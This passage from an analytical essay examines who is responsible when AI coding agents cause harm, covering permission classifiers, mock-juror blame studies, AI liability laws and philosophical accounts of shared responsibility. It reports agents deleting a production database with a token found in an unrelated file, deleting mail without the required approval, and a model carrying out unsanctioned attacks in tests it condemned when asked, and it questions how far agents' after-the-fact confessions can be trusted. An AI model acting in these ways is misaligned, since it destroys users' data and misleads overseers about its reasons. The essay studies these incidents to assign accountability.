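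Wu and colleagues tested the same idea on their 102 hidden-harm tasks with GLM-5.3-Flash. The agent went back to an earlier snapshot in 66 runs (65 per cent), not far from the previous 8 in 11. Harm remained in 35.3 per cent of runs, and in nearly all of these the agent never went back. These counts apparently exclude any final review by a user, so a careful user would lose less. On SABER, YoloFS left slightly more harm than no approval (21.2 against 19.7 per cent). The difference is about ten tasks, each run once, and may be chance. However, YoloFS cannot take back a password that a command has sent to another machine.

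Neither group tested whether people would read the final list. Zhong and colleagues used a program to answer the prompts. On routine file operations, it answered an average of 0.4 prompts per task with YoloFS, compared with 0.9 with Claude Code's ordinary prompts, so a user would have fewer decisions to make. The film editor might still decide badly, and she would have a reason to accept the changes quickly, because YoloFS keeps the original files until she does and deleting `render-cache` would free no disk space before then.

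### Who takes part in each decision

| System | Who judges | What the judge receives | What it does not cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's auto mode | A separate model | The user's messages and the agent's tool calls | Most edits inside the project |
| Codex's Auto-review | A separate model | The same, plus tool outputs and the agent's visible messages | Whatever the sandbox allows |
| Caper | A separate model | The conversation and a report of the command's effects | Anything but shell commands |
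| YoloFS | The agent after each command, then the user | A list of changed files | Data that has already left the machine |

When a user asks an agent in auto mode to clean up a pull request and the agent force-pushes, the model proposed the command and the classifier allowed it. Both are Anthropic models by default, with Claude Sonnet 5 as the classifier, but customers can now choose a different classifier. Replacing either one might have prevented the harm.

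The people who write the classifier's rules also help determine what an agent can do, long before the session starts. In March, Anthropic's default rules blocked an agent from pushing changes directly to a project's main branch. By November they allowed it, unless some other rule applied. The same command from the same model can therefore be blocked or allowed because someone at Anthropic edited the rules. Anthropic's engineers also added the second stage, which lets through some of the dangerous actions that the first stage flags.

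Customers can write rules too. According to Vorwerck, engineers at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, use deny rules against the most dangerous commands, such as recursive deletes. A manager at Garner Health set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at Gusto, switches out of auto mode and checks each call himself when he works on production systems. He told Vorwerck, "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens."

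Kunsman knows which mode he is in and what it misses. For a user who has never changed the settings, Anthropic chose auto mode and showed a notice the first time. Her part in the decision is mostly the wording of her request, and the classifier's most common mistake is to read more permission into that wording than she gave.

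## How mock jurors, survey participants and statutes assign fault

An AI system cannot be a defendant or pay damages, so any compensation for what an agent destroys has to come from a person or a company. Many people still blame the AI. Public views on blame, a court's division of fault and the amount each party must pay under a contract can all differ.

### Mock jurors and a deleted database

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 people in the United States to judge invented accidents involving AI as if they were jurors. They first learned a simplified legal test, in which an action counted as fault only if a careful person would have acted differently, the harm would probably not have happened without it, and harm of that kind was foreseeable. Each participant then judged two of four accidents.

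In one of them, two neighbours share a server. Mr V, who owns an online electronics shop, manages the server. He has not labelled the files, and he has ignored two emails recommending labels and free backups. Mr U, who owns a restaurant, gives the server's password to an AI system called GenAIZ and asks it to fix his slow website, without mentioning Mr V's data. GenAIZ finds the disk full, assumes that order data more than a week old is useless, and deletes it without asking. Most of it belongs to Mr V, who loses $100,000.

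The agent's mistake resembles the one in the film editor's case, but here the person who lost the data had not given the agent its task. The participants also learned that GenAIZ's maker, Z Inc., could easily have added a confirmation prompt before file deletions. Because Z Inc. both developed and sold the system, participants could not divide fault between a model company and a harness designer.

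In the first phase, participants divided 100 per cent of the fault among the victim, the user, the company and the AI system. Of the 190 who passed the comprehension checks on both accidents, 69 (36 per cent) gave the AI system some fault at least once. Participants gave it some fault in 37.1 per cent of judgments about the data-loss case and 39.6 per cent about a leaked manuscript, but in only 15.6 and 9.5 per cent about two accidents in which the company had not contributed to the harm.

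Some participants treated the AI as an independent actor. One gave GenAIZ 65 per cent of the fault for deleting business data "without checking with anyone first", and left Z Inc. out because it wasn't directly involved. Another gave GenAIZ 35 per cent but said it could only delete files "if the parameters from the deployer allow it to". This second participant had noticed the harness's role, though the scenario never mentions a harness. Participants who thought AI systems could plan or feel gave them barely more fault than other participants did.

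### Where the AI's share went

In the second phase, Nguyen and colleagues told participants that an AI system cannot legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again. Participants had assigned the AI a share in 97 judgments and now had to reassign that share to the other parties. Whether the victim or the user unfairly received some of it depends on how one thinks it should have been redistributed.

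For example, three participants all began by assigning 10 per cent of the fault in the manuscript case to the victim, 40 per cent to the company, 35 per cent to the user and 15 per cent to the AI. The table shows how they divided the fault the second time.

| Victim / company / user | Shift, if the company should take the AI's whole share | Shift, if all three shares should grow in proportion |
|---|---|---|
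| 10 / 55 / 35 | No | No |
| 12 / 47 / 41 | Yes | No |
| 25 / 30 / 45 | Yes | Yes |

By the stricter standard, under which the company takes the AI's whole share of the fault, the victim or the user took on part of that share in 71 of 97 judgments (73 per cent). By the proportional standard, they did so in 26 of 95 (27 per cent). American courts commonly use proportional division when one party at fault cannot pay, so the lower figure is better evidence that people shift blame onto victims and users. Even that figure may include judgments that changed for reasons unrelated to the AI, because the researchers had no comparison group that divided the fault twice without the new information.

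There are legal arguments for the stricter standard. Employers generally answer for their employees' carelessness, and in one Pennsylvania case the court added the employee's 19 per cent of the fault to the employer's own 45. Nguyen and colleagues note that the company could likewise be held responsible for the AI's share. But it is not obvious who the employer would be in the data-loss case. Mr U chose the task and handed over the password, so he looks at least as much like GenAIZ's employer as the company that made it does.

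With the AI excluded from the calculation, participants assigned Mr V an average of 41.2 per cent of the fault for the lost data. The researchers had written the scenario to suggest about 50 per cent for him and 25 for Z Inc. In one group of 51 judgments, 17 put Mr V's share between 50 and 70 per cent, which in some states would mean he received no compensation.

The order of the shares of fault is more reliable than their size. Nguyen and colleagues asked participants whether each party had contributed to the harm, should have prevented it and could have prevented it. When these answers implied that one party was more at fault than another, participants gave it at least as large a share in 84 per cent of comparisons. When a participant gave identical answers about two parties, the two shares were within 10 points of each other only 37 per cent of the time.

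### From shares of fault to money

US states have different rules for turning shares of fault into payments. Under *comparative negligence*, the victim's share of fault reduces the compensation. Some states deny compensation to a victim who bears half the fault or more, and a few deny it to a victim who bears any. States also differ on whether each defendant owes only its own share or the victim can collect the whole award from one defendant (*joint and several liability*).

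In an invented example, a victim loses $100,000 and jurors first give the victim 40 per cent of the fault, the company 30, the user 10 and the AI 20. The user has no money. The table shows how much the victim collects, depending on who takes on the AI's 20 per cent.

| Rule | Company absorbs them | User absorbs them | Victim absorbs them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim's share deducted; each defendant owes its own share | $50,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
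| Victim's share deducted; the company can owe the whole award | $60,000 | $60,000 | $40,000 |
| Nothing for a victim with half the fault or more; each defendant owes its own share | $50,000 | $30,000 | $0 |
| Nothing for a victim with any fault | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for companies and users who carelessly deploy or use generative AI. This protects the victim when blame shifts to a user who cannot pay, but does little when blame shifts to the victim (second row). In 23 of the 97 judgments, only the victim was assigned part of the AI's share of the blame.

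The third phase tested whether jurors would adjust their findings to get around such rules. Participants learned one set of rules and watched a calculator convert their percentages into dollars. Among those who learned a rule with a cut-off, 10 of 258 judgments crossed it, compared with 3 of 131 in the group that learned rules without a cut-off. One participant lowered Mr V's share from 50 to 49 per cent, just enough to preserve his compensation, and gave much the same reasons as before. The researchers conclude that jurors would rarely invent fault to help a victim, but their estimates for individual rules are imprecise. For one rule, the plausible effect ranged from a slight decrease to a 15-point increase.

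### Ratings when the AI chose the means

The mock jurors' shares had to add up to 100. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) had participants in the UK and the US rate each party separately, so they could blame every party heavily. Participants rated each party from 0 to 100 on causality, blame and how far it could foresee the harm. They also rated how likely the outcome would have been without that party.

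In the story, an AI system breaks into hundreds of bank accounts after talking to a user, Henry Brown. The versions differ in how much the AI decides. At low agency, Brown tells it to get money by hacking the accounts. At medium agency, he asks it to "generate money quickly" and it chooses hacking. At high agency, he only mentions that he wants money for a political campaign, and the AI picks both the goal and the means. Most accidents with coding agents are closest to medium agency, because the user sets a legitimate goal and the model proposes the harmful step.

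The table shows average blame ratings from three of their experiments, each with different participants.

| Version | User | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low agency | 87 | 47 | – |
| Medium agency | 50 | 74 | – |
| High agency | 49 | 73 | – |
| Low agency, with a developer | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| Medium agency, with a developer | 36 | 68 | 82 |
| Low agency, AI in two parts | 93 | Language model 48, tool 50 | – |
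| Medium agency, AI in two parts | 28 | Language model 70, tool 79 | – |

Participants shifted blame from Brown to the AI when the AI chose the means, and letting it choose the goal as well made no further difference. When the AI had little agency, participants thought the theft would have been about as unlikely without Brown as without the AI, yet they blamed Brown far more. These judgments about what would have happened are close to a measure of causal share, but they did not determine how much blame people assigned.

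People also judge humans more harshly than AIs for the same act. When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that the AI made the vague request and Brown chose to hack the bank, Brown's blame averaged about 94 and the AI's about 26.

At medium agency, adding a developer that had skipped proper security tests lowered Brown's blame from 50 to 36. The AI's rating fell from 74 to 68, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The new version also had Brown go grocery shopping while the AI worked, although the developer expected users to supervise it. That should have increased his blame, so the developer's presence may have lowered it by more than 14 points, but the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two changes.

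In the last two rows, the AI consists of a language model that plans and an "agentic tool" that carries out the plan. At medium agency, participants blamed the tool more than the language model, even though the model had directed it. This is the closest either study comes to separating the model from the harness, but the tool retrieves passwords "autonomously", which makes it sound like a second decision-maker. A real harness follows rules that people chose. Splitting the AI in two also cut Brown's blame to 28, although his conduct was the same. The way a lawyer or journalist describes an agent could therefore affect how much blame its user receives.

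Both studies give participants settled facts. Carro and Lagnado's story begins with what investigators have "confirmed", whereas in the PocketOS case nobody outside the companies knows whether Cursor asked for approval. Neither study tested whether people blame a user more for approving the command or for switching off approval prompts. Nguyen and colleagues' participants all had a university degree, unlike many jurors, and did not hear opposing lawyers or deliberate. The study's test of fault also left out part of what a victim must prove in a US negligence case, including that the defendant owed a duty of care.

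### Laws that stop a defendant from blaming the AI

Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). The defendant may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of anyone else.

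The law firm Baker Botts describes the ban as narrow and writes that some AI developers had tried to use this defence. AB 316 does not make anyone automatically liable. According to *AB 316 (Krell)*, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of an earlier draft, existing law makes people responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care, except to the extent that the injured person was also careless.

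If the data-loss case happened in California, neither Z Inc. nor Mr U could avoid liability by arguing that GenAIZ had acted alone. Z Inc. could still point to Mr V's missing backups, and Mr U could argue that he had no way to foresee the deletion. Much like the instruction in the second phase of the experiment, California's ban on the first argument removes the AI from the parties to blame but does not specify who takes over its share, so jurors could still shift some of it to the victim or the user.

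A Canadian tribunal rejected a similar argument in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline's website chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about claiming a bereavement fare. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal held the airline responsible for all the information on its website and ordered it to pay damages. The case offers limited guidance on an agent that deletes data while following a user's request, because it concerned false information that a company gave its own customer and the tribunal handles small claims.

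### Laws that divide fault among companies and users

In May 2026, Colorado's legislature replaced the state's earlier AI Act with one that includes a rule for dividing fault between companies that make AI and those that use it. The new act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026), a federal lawsuit had challenged the earlier act on constitutional grounds and led to a stay of enforcement.

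Under Colorado's new act, courts decide how much of the fault lies with the developer and how much with the deployer. Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology* explains that a developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way the developer intended, documented, marketed or agreed to by contract. Deployers remain liable for their own conduct, including uses the developer did not intend. The act adds no joint and several liability beyond what existing law provides.

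These rules apply only to discrimination suits over important decisions about people in areas such as jobs, housing, lending, insurance and health care, so they would not cover a deleted database. The act also creates no new right for individuals to sue, according to the official summary, Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology*. If a legislature applied a similar intended-use rule to coding agents, a user who ignored Anthropic's advice to run bypass mode only on isolated machines might bear the loss alone, even if the company knew how many people use that mode.

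The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the company was careless. When several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the whole amount from any of them. If a harness maker and a model company were both liable for the deletion of someone's data, the owner would not have to work out how much each contributed.

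But the directive would help few of the people in the published cases. Only individuals can claim under it, and it covers destroyed data only if nobody used the data for professional purposes. PocketOS would have no claim. The film editor could claim for home movies, but probably not for films she made for clients.

### What a contract can change

A contract can change who pays for a loss without changing who was at fault. Software companies commonly limit their liability to a customer, often to the fees the customer has paid. Suppose a court found a vendor 30 per cent at fault for a customer's $100,000 loss, but the contract limited the vendor's liability to $240 in annual fees. If the court enforced the limit, the customer would collect $240 from the vendor, which would still be 30 per cent at fault.

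Claude Code's bypass-mode dialog, in which users accept responsibility, may also matter in a dispute. A court would have to decide what the user had agreed to give up and whether the law allows it. The EU directive does not let companies exclude or limit their liability to the injured person by contract. Colorado's new act, according to Mondaq's *Colorado Replaces Landmark AI Act*, voids clauses that would protect a company from liability for its own part in unlawful discrimination.

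A contract also normally binds only the people who agreed to it. Mr U may have accepted Z Inc.'s terms, but Mr V did not, so those terms would not ordinarily take away Mr V's right to sue. When the user and the victim are the same person, as with the film editor, the terms she accepted can limit her claim. She is also in the worst position if jurors shift the AI's share of the fault, because whatever they move to the user or the victim falls on her.

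Cursor buys its models from companies such as Anthropic, so a claim over one of its agents could involve two vendors. Nguyen and colleagues left the split of liability between vendors out of their experiment because companies can settle it by contract, before or after an accident. If they do, courts and the public may never see why the companies attributed a given share of the loss to the model and the rest to the harness.

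## Arguments for dividing an act between model and designer

Companies that settle a claim privately can split the cost however they like, but justifying a particular split takes an argument. Writers on AI agents have made three kinds. Some hold whoever gave the agent its access responsible for the harm. Others argue that the model bears some of the responsibility, which in practice falls to the company that trained it. Still others treat the model and the harness as one actor and think it is a mistake to judge either alone.

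### Blaming whoever granted the access

A legal commentary on Mondaq describes the PocketOS deletion as a chain of four governance failures: a token with unlimited powers, an API that deleted without confirmation, backups that were deleted along with the original data, and no required human approval for irreversible commands. The author writes that "if the PocketOS story has a villain, it's not the AI," and argues that a technical employee or contractor taking a shortcut could have done the same damage.

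*PostgresSQL Volume lost* (2026) supports this view better than the commentary does. It is a post by a Railway customer who lost a volume eleven days before PocketOS did. The customer's database had two volumes attached at the same place and would not start, so the customer deleted one with `volumeDelete`, but it was the one that held the production data. The post doesn't mention an AI agent. Apparently a person trying to clear a fault made much the same mistake with the same request, which suggests that Railway's API was dangerous whoever was using it.

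Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, makes the related point, about a database incident, that the possible damage depends on what the agent can reach, which a warning in the prompt does not limit. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts the main responsibility on the wrapper (roughly, the harness) as a stand-in for the designer's intent. The model only returns text and tool requests for the wrapper to approve. The user keeps final responsibility for the decision to use the service.

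The comparison with a contractor also supports dividing responsibility. A client who leaves keys lying around is careless, but a contractor who finds one in an unrelated drawer and uses it to empty the storeroom has done something wrong too. If a model does the same, nobody can sue it, but people can reasonably ask its developer why it behaved that way.

Models with the same access overstep at different rates. In AISI's live tests, five models took no unsanctioned action, while Mythos 5 took 17. The commentary also claims that AI agents have no judgment at all, but even if "judgment" is the wrong word, something that varies between models affects the harm, and access rules don't explain it.

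### The model's own share

The strongest reason to attribute part of the act to the model is that the agent at PocketOS used a token for a purpose nobody had authorised. Railway could limit the damage and Crane could have stored fewer secrets, but neither could make the model less likely to look for a token. Only further training can change that in every harness at once. Anthropic accepted a similar point when it promised to train against Mythos 5's conduct in Anthropic's own tests.

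"The model's share" is therefore shorthand for a share that belongs to people at the developer. With open-weight models, it may belong to someone else, since a customer can retrain the model before using it.

Critics of this view can point to the experiments, in which GLM-5.3 did harm on 28 per cent of tasks in one harness and 77 per cent in another. A developer therefore cannot promise much about how a model will behave in other companies' harnesses. This fairly limits the developer's responsibility, but less so when the model and harness are often used together. Anthropic knew that Cursor's customers used Claude, and it could have tested Claude in Cursor.

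Training also involves a trade-off. A model that stopped at every mismatched credential would be safe but nearly useless, so some overreach will remain after any reasonable amount of training. The developer's fault would then depend on whether it struck a sensible balance, which is hard to judge from one accident. Anthropic made a similar trade-off when it chose to let more dangerous actions through its classifier in return for fewer interruptions.

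### Model and harness as one actor

Bai and colleagues call safety "a joint property of the model and the harness." *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) reaches a similar view from evidence about performance on ordinary tasks. It cites an early study in which agents using an interface built for reading, editing and testing code solved 12.5 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench, a set of real software faults, at the first attempt. That score is very low by current standards, but if redesigning the interface changed what the same class of model could do, the score did not depend on the model alone.

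Some of an agent's code belongs to neither the model nor the designer. Fu and colleagues treat the code that agents write for themselves and reuse, such as scripts and tests, as a third element alongside the model's abilities and the harness's infrastructure. Suppose the film editor's agent writes a clean-up script on Monday, and a scheduled run of that script deletes her films on Friday. The model wrote the script and the harness stored it, but neither was making a decision when the script deleted the files.

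But parts that act together can still be tested separately. According to *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026), anyone who credits a component should state what changed, which outcome it affected and what resources it used. Such claims therefore need a clear comparison, which the paper doesn't rule out. It's also unclear why the single actor should end at the harness. Railway's API was outside Cursor, but without it the volume would have survived.

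Carro and Lagnado suggest describing the language model as the instigator and the tool that acts on its plan as the executor. This suits their story, in which the tool works autonomously, but it suits a real harness less well because a harness follows rules that people wrote.

Treating model and harness as one actor is the right way to test an agent, since users only encounter the combination, but it is a poor way to decide who answers for the harm. No single company made "Cursor with Opus 4.6 and PocketOS's settings", so each company involved could say the combination was someone else's responsibility.

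### The problem of many hands

Political theorists faced this difficulty long before AI agents. Thompson (1980) asked who is responsible for a government's decision when many officials contributed to it in different ways, which he called the problem of many hands. He argued for judging each official by what that person caused and chose, and rejected the two usual answers, which assign responsibility by rank or to the group as a whole.

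Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, sets out the two tests. A person passes the causal test if the outcome would not have happened without their act or omission, and the volitional test if they could have done otherwise, allowing for ignorance and compulsion. Passing the causal test makes someone one cause among many, but not necessarily the main cause or responsible for the whole outcome.

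Thompson also rejects the excuse "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have". If it worked for one person, it would work for anyone else who would have done it, and nobody would be responsible. Amazon's argument that any developer tool or manual change could have caused the Kiro outage partly resembles this excuse. It may show that the access controls needed fixing, but it doesn't excuse the people who let Kiro proceed.

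When no individual's mistake seems large enough to explain a disaster, Thompson looks for responsibility among the people who designed the arrangement, or who could have changed it and didn't. For the future, he wants organisations to appoint independent, knowledgeable overseers who answer for monitoring the structure. He admits the irony of solving a problem of many hands by adding more of them. Oversight is harder with a coding agent, because an organisation can appoint its own overseer, but nobody had authority over Anthropic, Cursor, Railway and PocketOS together.

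In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing and added three other barriers to accountability: treating bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and letting companies own software without being liable for it. Each has a counterpart with AI agents. Vendors say that models sometimes make mistakes, Cooper spoke of a "rogue customer AI", and contracts cap what a vendor pays. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) updated all four barriers for machine learning.

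Delegation between agents makes the problem worse, according to *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026). A company's chain of command settles who is ultimately responsible, but an agent in charge of subagents has only a limited view of their reasoning, and the subagents act without the wider context.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias argues in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that nobody can justly be held responsible for what some machines do. He reasons that people are responsible only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose otherwise. Normally a machine's manual passes control from manufacturer to operator. The operator is then responsible for the result if the machine works as the manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't.

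Matthias thinks machines that learn break this arrangement. One of his examples is a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office building and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so he misses a business meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted what the lift would learn, and the operator didn't choose it. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge.

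He also explains why adding a human checker isn't an easy solution. If a system diagnoses cancer in places without specialists, requiring a specialist to confirm each diagnosis would defeat its purpose. Permission prompts have a milder version of this problem. Checking a command usually takes less effort than writing it, so an agent with prompts is still useful, but people adopt agents largely to avoid attending to every step.

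Coding agents fit the argument only in part. Most run on models whose training has finished, so they don't change in use as the lift does. Nobody can predict each action, but their makers can measure how often a kind of action happens, as Anthropic did for the overreach that its classifier missed. Thompson's account of ignorance is a good reply to the argument. An executive can be at fault for a mistake they didn't foresee, as long as mistakes of that kind were probable. By that standard, a model company can be responsible for deletions even if it cannot predict a deletion on 24 April.

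Matthias accepts that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without advertising the danger. By the time The Irish Times (2023) interviewed him, he thought closing the gap meant tackling large companies such as Google and Apple, which is mainly a question about power.

### The moral crumple zone

People can also hold the wrong person responsible. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) applies the term to a human operator who absorbs the blame for an automated system they barely controlled. This protects the system's reputation at the operator's expense.

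Her first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. The press blamed human error, although managers had ignored recurring trouble with the filters and the designers had left out the gauge. Elish claims only that attention went no further than the operators, not that they were blameless.

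A permission prompt that shows `python3 setup.py` but not what the script deletes is a little like that control room. Of the people in the published cases, Yue fits the idea better than Grigorev does. She blamed herself, but she could not have seen whether compaction had dropped her instruction. Grigorev could have read a list of resources and had turned down good advice.

An article on AIhub adds that the human does the work of preventing failures, while the system gets the credit for being reliable. Similarly, if a user refuses a bad command and the agent then finishes the job, the record shows a successful session.

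### Why necessary causes have no percentages

None of these accounts gives a numerical division of responsibility, and causation alone cannot provide one. Suppose a deletion needed both a harmful proposal and an unrestricted token. Removing either would have prevented all the harm, so each has a causal share of 100 per cent.

The Shapley method used for the attack tests can also divide credit for a harm among its causes, by averaging over every order in which they could have been put in place. In each order, the harm happens only once the last necessary cause is present, so that cause gets all the credit. Each cause comes last equally often, so each of *n* necessary causes gets 1/*n*. The shares therefore depend on how someone counts the causes. The table applies the rule to PocketOS, assuming for illustration that every listed cause was necessary.

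| List of causes | Agent (model and harness) | PocketOS | Railway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's request; stored token; token's powers; immediate deletion | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| The same, with Railway's two counted as one | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| The first list, with the agent's search for a token counted separately | 40% | 20% | 40% |

The facts are the same in every row. Someone who wanted to blame Anthropic could keep splitting the agent's conduct into steps until the agent had most of the total.

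Shares of blame don't have to add up to 100 per cent. The philosophical article *Being implicated* gives the example of a man trapped under a beam after an earthquake. Three passers-by hear him and walk on. Lifting the beam would have taken two of them. If only one had cared, the other two would still have walked on, so no single person's indifference explains the death, yet it seems fitting to be indignant at all three over it. If two of them later turned out to be worse people than anyone thought, the third would be no less to blame.

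*Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) proposes calculating shares of responsibility from a record of an agent's run. The method requires people to agree in advance how much weight each dimension of responsibility should have. Better records would settle many disputes about what happened, but the percentages would come from those weights. In the paper's worked example, the user's share stays negligible unless the user authorised the action or someone had disclosed the risk, which is one reason the wording of a bypass-mode warning matters.

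### Duty, foresight and the cheapest prevention

Duty is one of three further considerations that can justify an unequal split between necessary causes. In Thompson's example of an oil spill, an executive may have contributed less than the workers on the rig and still deserve to be named as a main cause, because preventing such spills was the executive's job. Similarly, a host that sells storage has a duty to protect it, which a model company doesn't share. Cursor took on a duty when it advertised protection against destructive actions.

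Responsibility also depends on what each party could foresee. Railway's employee had explained the immediate deletion in *Postgres volume lost* before the PocketOS accident, so the company could hardly claim the danger was a surprise. Crane knew the token existed but says he did not know what it could do.

The last consideration is cost. Many legal scholars think the party that could have avoided an accident most cheaply, the "cheapest cost avoider", should bear the loss, because it then has a reason to prevent accidents. Suppose, with invented figures, that a host could add a deletion delay for $50,000, while each of its 10,000 customers could spend $100 of staff time looking for stray tokens. The searches would cost $1 million in total, twenty times as much as the delay, and the delay would still work for customers who forget to search.

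"Cheapest" has to mean cheapest for the protection obtained. Clicking "no" takes a user almost no effort, but most of Anthropic's testers didn't do it, so relying on users to refuse gives little protection. The other parties should still bear some responsibility, or they would lose their reasons to be careful. PocketOS, for example, could have kept a recent copy of its database with another company. Crane didn't need to know anything about Railway's tokens to see the value of that, so the missing copy is the best argument for giving PocketOS some of the responsibility.

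### Five questions for a mishap

These considerations suggest five questions to ask about any accident. The table gives the answers for PocketOS and Yue's inbox, as far as the public record allows.

| Question | PocketOS | OpenClaw inbox |
|---|---|---|
| Was the relevant fact or instruction in the model's context? | The project's rules, probably. What the volume held, apparently not, though the agent could have checked. **Exact context unknown.** | Yue gave the instruction, but compaction may have removed it. **Unknown.** |
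| Was the act authorised? | No. Nobody asked for a deletion, and the token was for domains. **Whether anyone approved the command is unknown.** | No. She had told the agent to wait for her approval. |
| Would another model have done it in the same harness? | **Unknown.** | **Unknown.** |
| Would this model have done it in another harness? | **Unknown.** A harness that blocked network access would have stopped the request. | **Unknown.** The routine had worked for weeks on a small inbox. |
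| Who could have prevented it most cheaply? | Railway, with the delay it added within days. | Probably OpenClaw's developers, by keeping such instructions out of compaction. Yue could have limited the agent's access, **if her set-up allowed it.** |

The first question should be read more broadly than it is worded. A model cannot act on a fact it doesn't have, but it can often get the fact with one harmless command. The PocketOS agent could have asked Railway which services used the volume, and the film editor's agent could have listed the files in `render-cache`. Both lacked the information partly because the model failed to look. Yue's agent could not have looked up the missing instruction, because it had no sign that one had ever existed.

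In both cases, whether the agent was authorised is the easiest question to settle, and the answer counts against the agent. If someone at PocketOS had clicked through a prompt, that would complicate the answer there, because it would show that they allowed the command, though not that they understood it.

Settling the two questions about replacement would take reruns like AISI's. For PocketOS, they would have to start from the text the model received just before it searched for a token, which Cursor would have to supply. If nine models in ten deleted the volume, replacing Opus 4.6 would hardly have helped, so the causal share of choosing it would be small. That would not excuse its developer, because Thompson rejects the excuse that "any other model would have done it", and it would mean that several developers had the same fault.

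### When conduct departs from stated values

A model's stated values are what it says it should do when someone asks. Its conduct can depart from them only if it had what it needed to apply them, so a mishap alone doesn't prove that a model doesn't mean what it says, though people often take it that way. If compaction removed Yue's instruction to wait, her agent deleted messages after a request to tidy an inbox, with the instruction no longer in its context. The deletion would then reflect a missing instruction and a missing check on the mailbox, and would not contradict the agent's stated values.

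Evidence of a real gap between a model's judgment and its actions has to show that the model recognised the problem before it acted, could have done something else, and went ahead anyway. The pattern should also repeat across runs, since a single run may be a rare exception. AISI's replays come closest, because Mythos 5 usually condemned the attack when the researchers asked about it but still carried it out when it resumed the task. Opus 4.7's break-ins are weaker evidence because in two of the four runs it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. It misjudged the facts in those runs, and the mistake may or may not have been a convenient one.

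PocketOS falls between the two. The agent had rules against destructive actions, but the one it quoted was about Git, and nobody has published what the model wrote before it sent the deletion request. A tester could ask Opus 4.6 in a fresh session whether an agent should delete a volume with a token it had found in an unrelated file, and then run the staging task. If the model answers no but deletes the volume in many runs, its conduct departs from its stated values. If it answers yes, training should start with the values themselves. If it answers no and almost never deletes the volume, Crane was unlucky, and the missing check at Railway explains more of what happened than the model's character does.

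### What an agent's apology is worth

Crane called the agent's explanation a written confession, and many readers took it as an account of why the agent deleted the volume.

An agent writes its apology from the log, after the event. When a user asks why it did something, the harness sends the model the conversation so far with the question added, and the model produces an answer that fits that text, usually including any rules in it. The model has no separate memory of its reasons, apart from any reasoning text the harness has kept. According to Crane, the confession listed the specific safety rules the agent had broken, but a model that receives a list of rules, a disaster and an angry question is likely to write such a list whatever produced the command.

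Some claims in an agent's apology are still useful because a reader can check them. A forum post, *Embrace the future, luddites*, reproduces more of the agent's text, including a statement that it had not read Railway's documentation before running the command. The log would quickly confirm or refute that. It could not fully confirm "I guessed instead of verifying", because it can show that the agent made no check but not that it guessed. Claims about the outside world need checking as well. Replit's agent had said a rollback would fail, but it worked when Lemkin tried it.

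An apology can also show which rules reached the model. Harnesses usually resend standing project rules with every request, so an agent that quotes one afterwards probably had it when it acted. Quoting an instruction from the conversation is weaker evidence, because the user's own question can put that instruction back into the context, as Yue's did.

In a discussion of Crane's post, *An AI agent deleted our production database. The agent's confession is below*, one commenter thought that asking an agent for its reasons misunderstands how it works. Another replied that people do no better, citing experiments in which split-brain patients made up justifications for decisions they had never made. The comparison is reasonable, but it is a reason to trust both kinds of explanation less. Investigators also have a complete record of what an agent received and did, which they rarely have for a person.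 Reasoning that the model wrote before the act is better evidence than an apology, though Mythos 5's bad arguments show that such reasoning can also mislead.

A tester could check how much an agent's apology reveals by editing the log and then asking the agent why it deleted the data. The edit could make a person appear to have sent the destructive command, or it could insert a deletion the agent never proposed. If the agent confesses to the invented deletion as fluently as to a real one, its confessions are useless as evidence of motive.

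Matthias notes that one meaning of being responsible is being able to explain one's intentions and beliefs when asked. Agents now produce such explanations on demand, which may be part of why people are tempted to blame them. But a person's apology also carries some promise about the future, while an agent's carries none unless someone saves the lesson where the next session will read it. Masad's apology to Lemkin was worth more than the agent's because he could make a repeat less likely by separating the databases.
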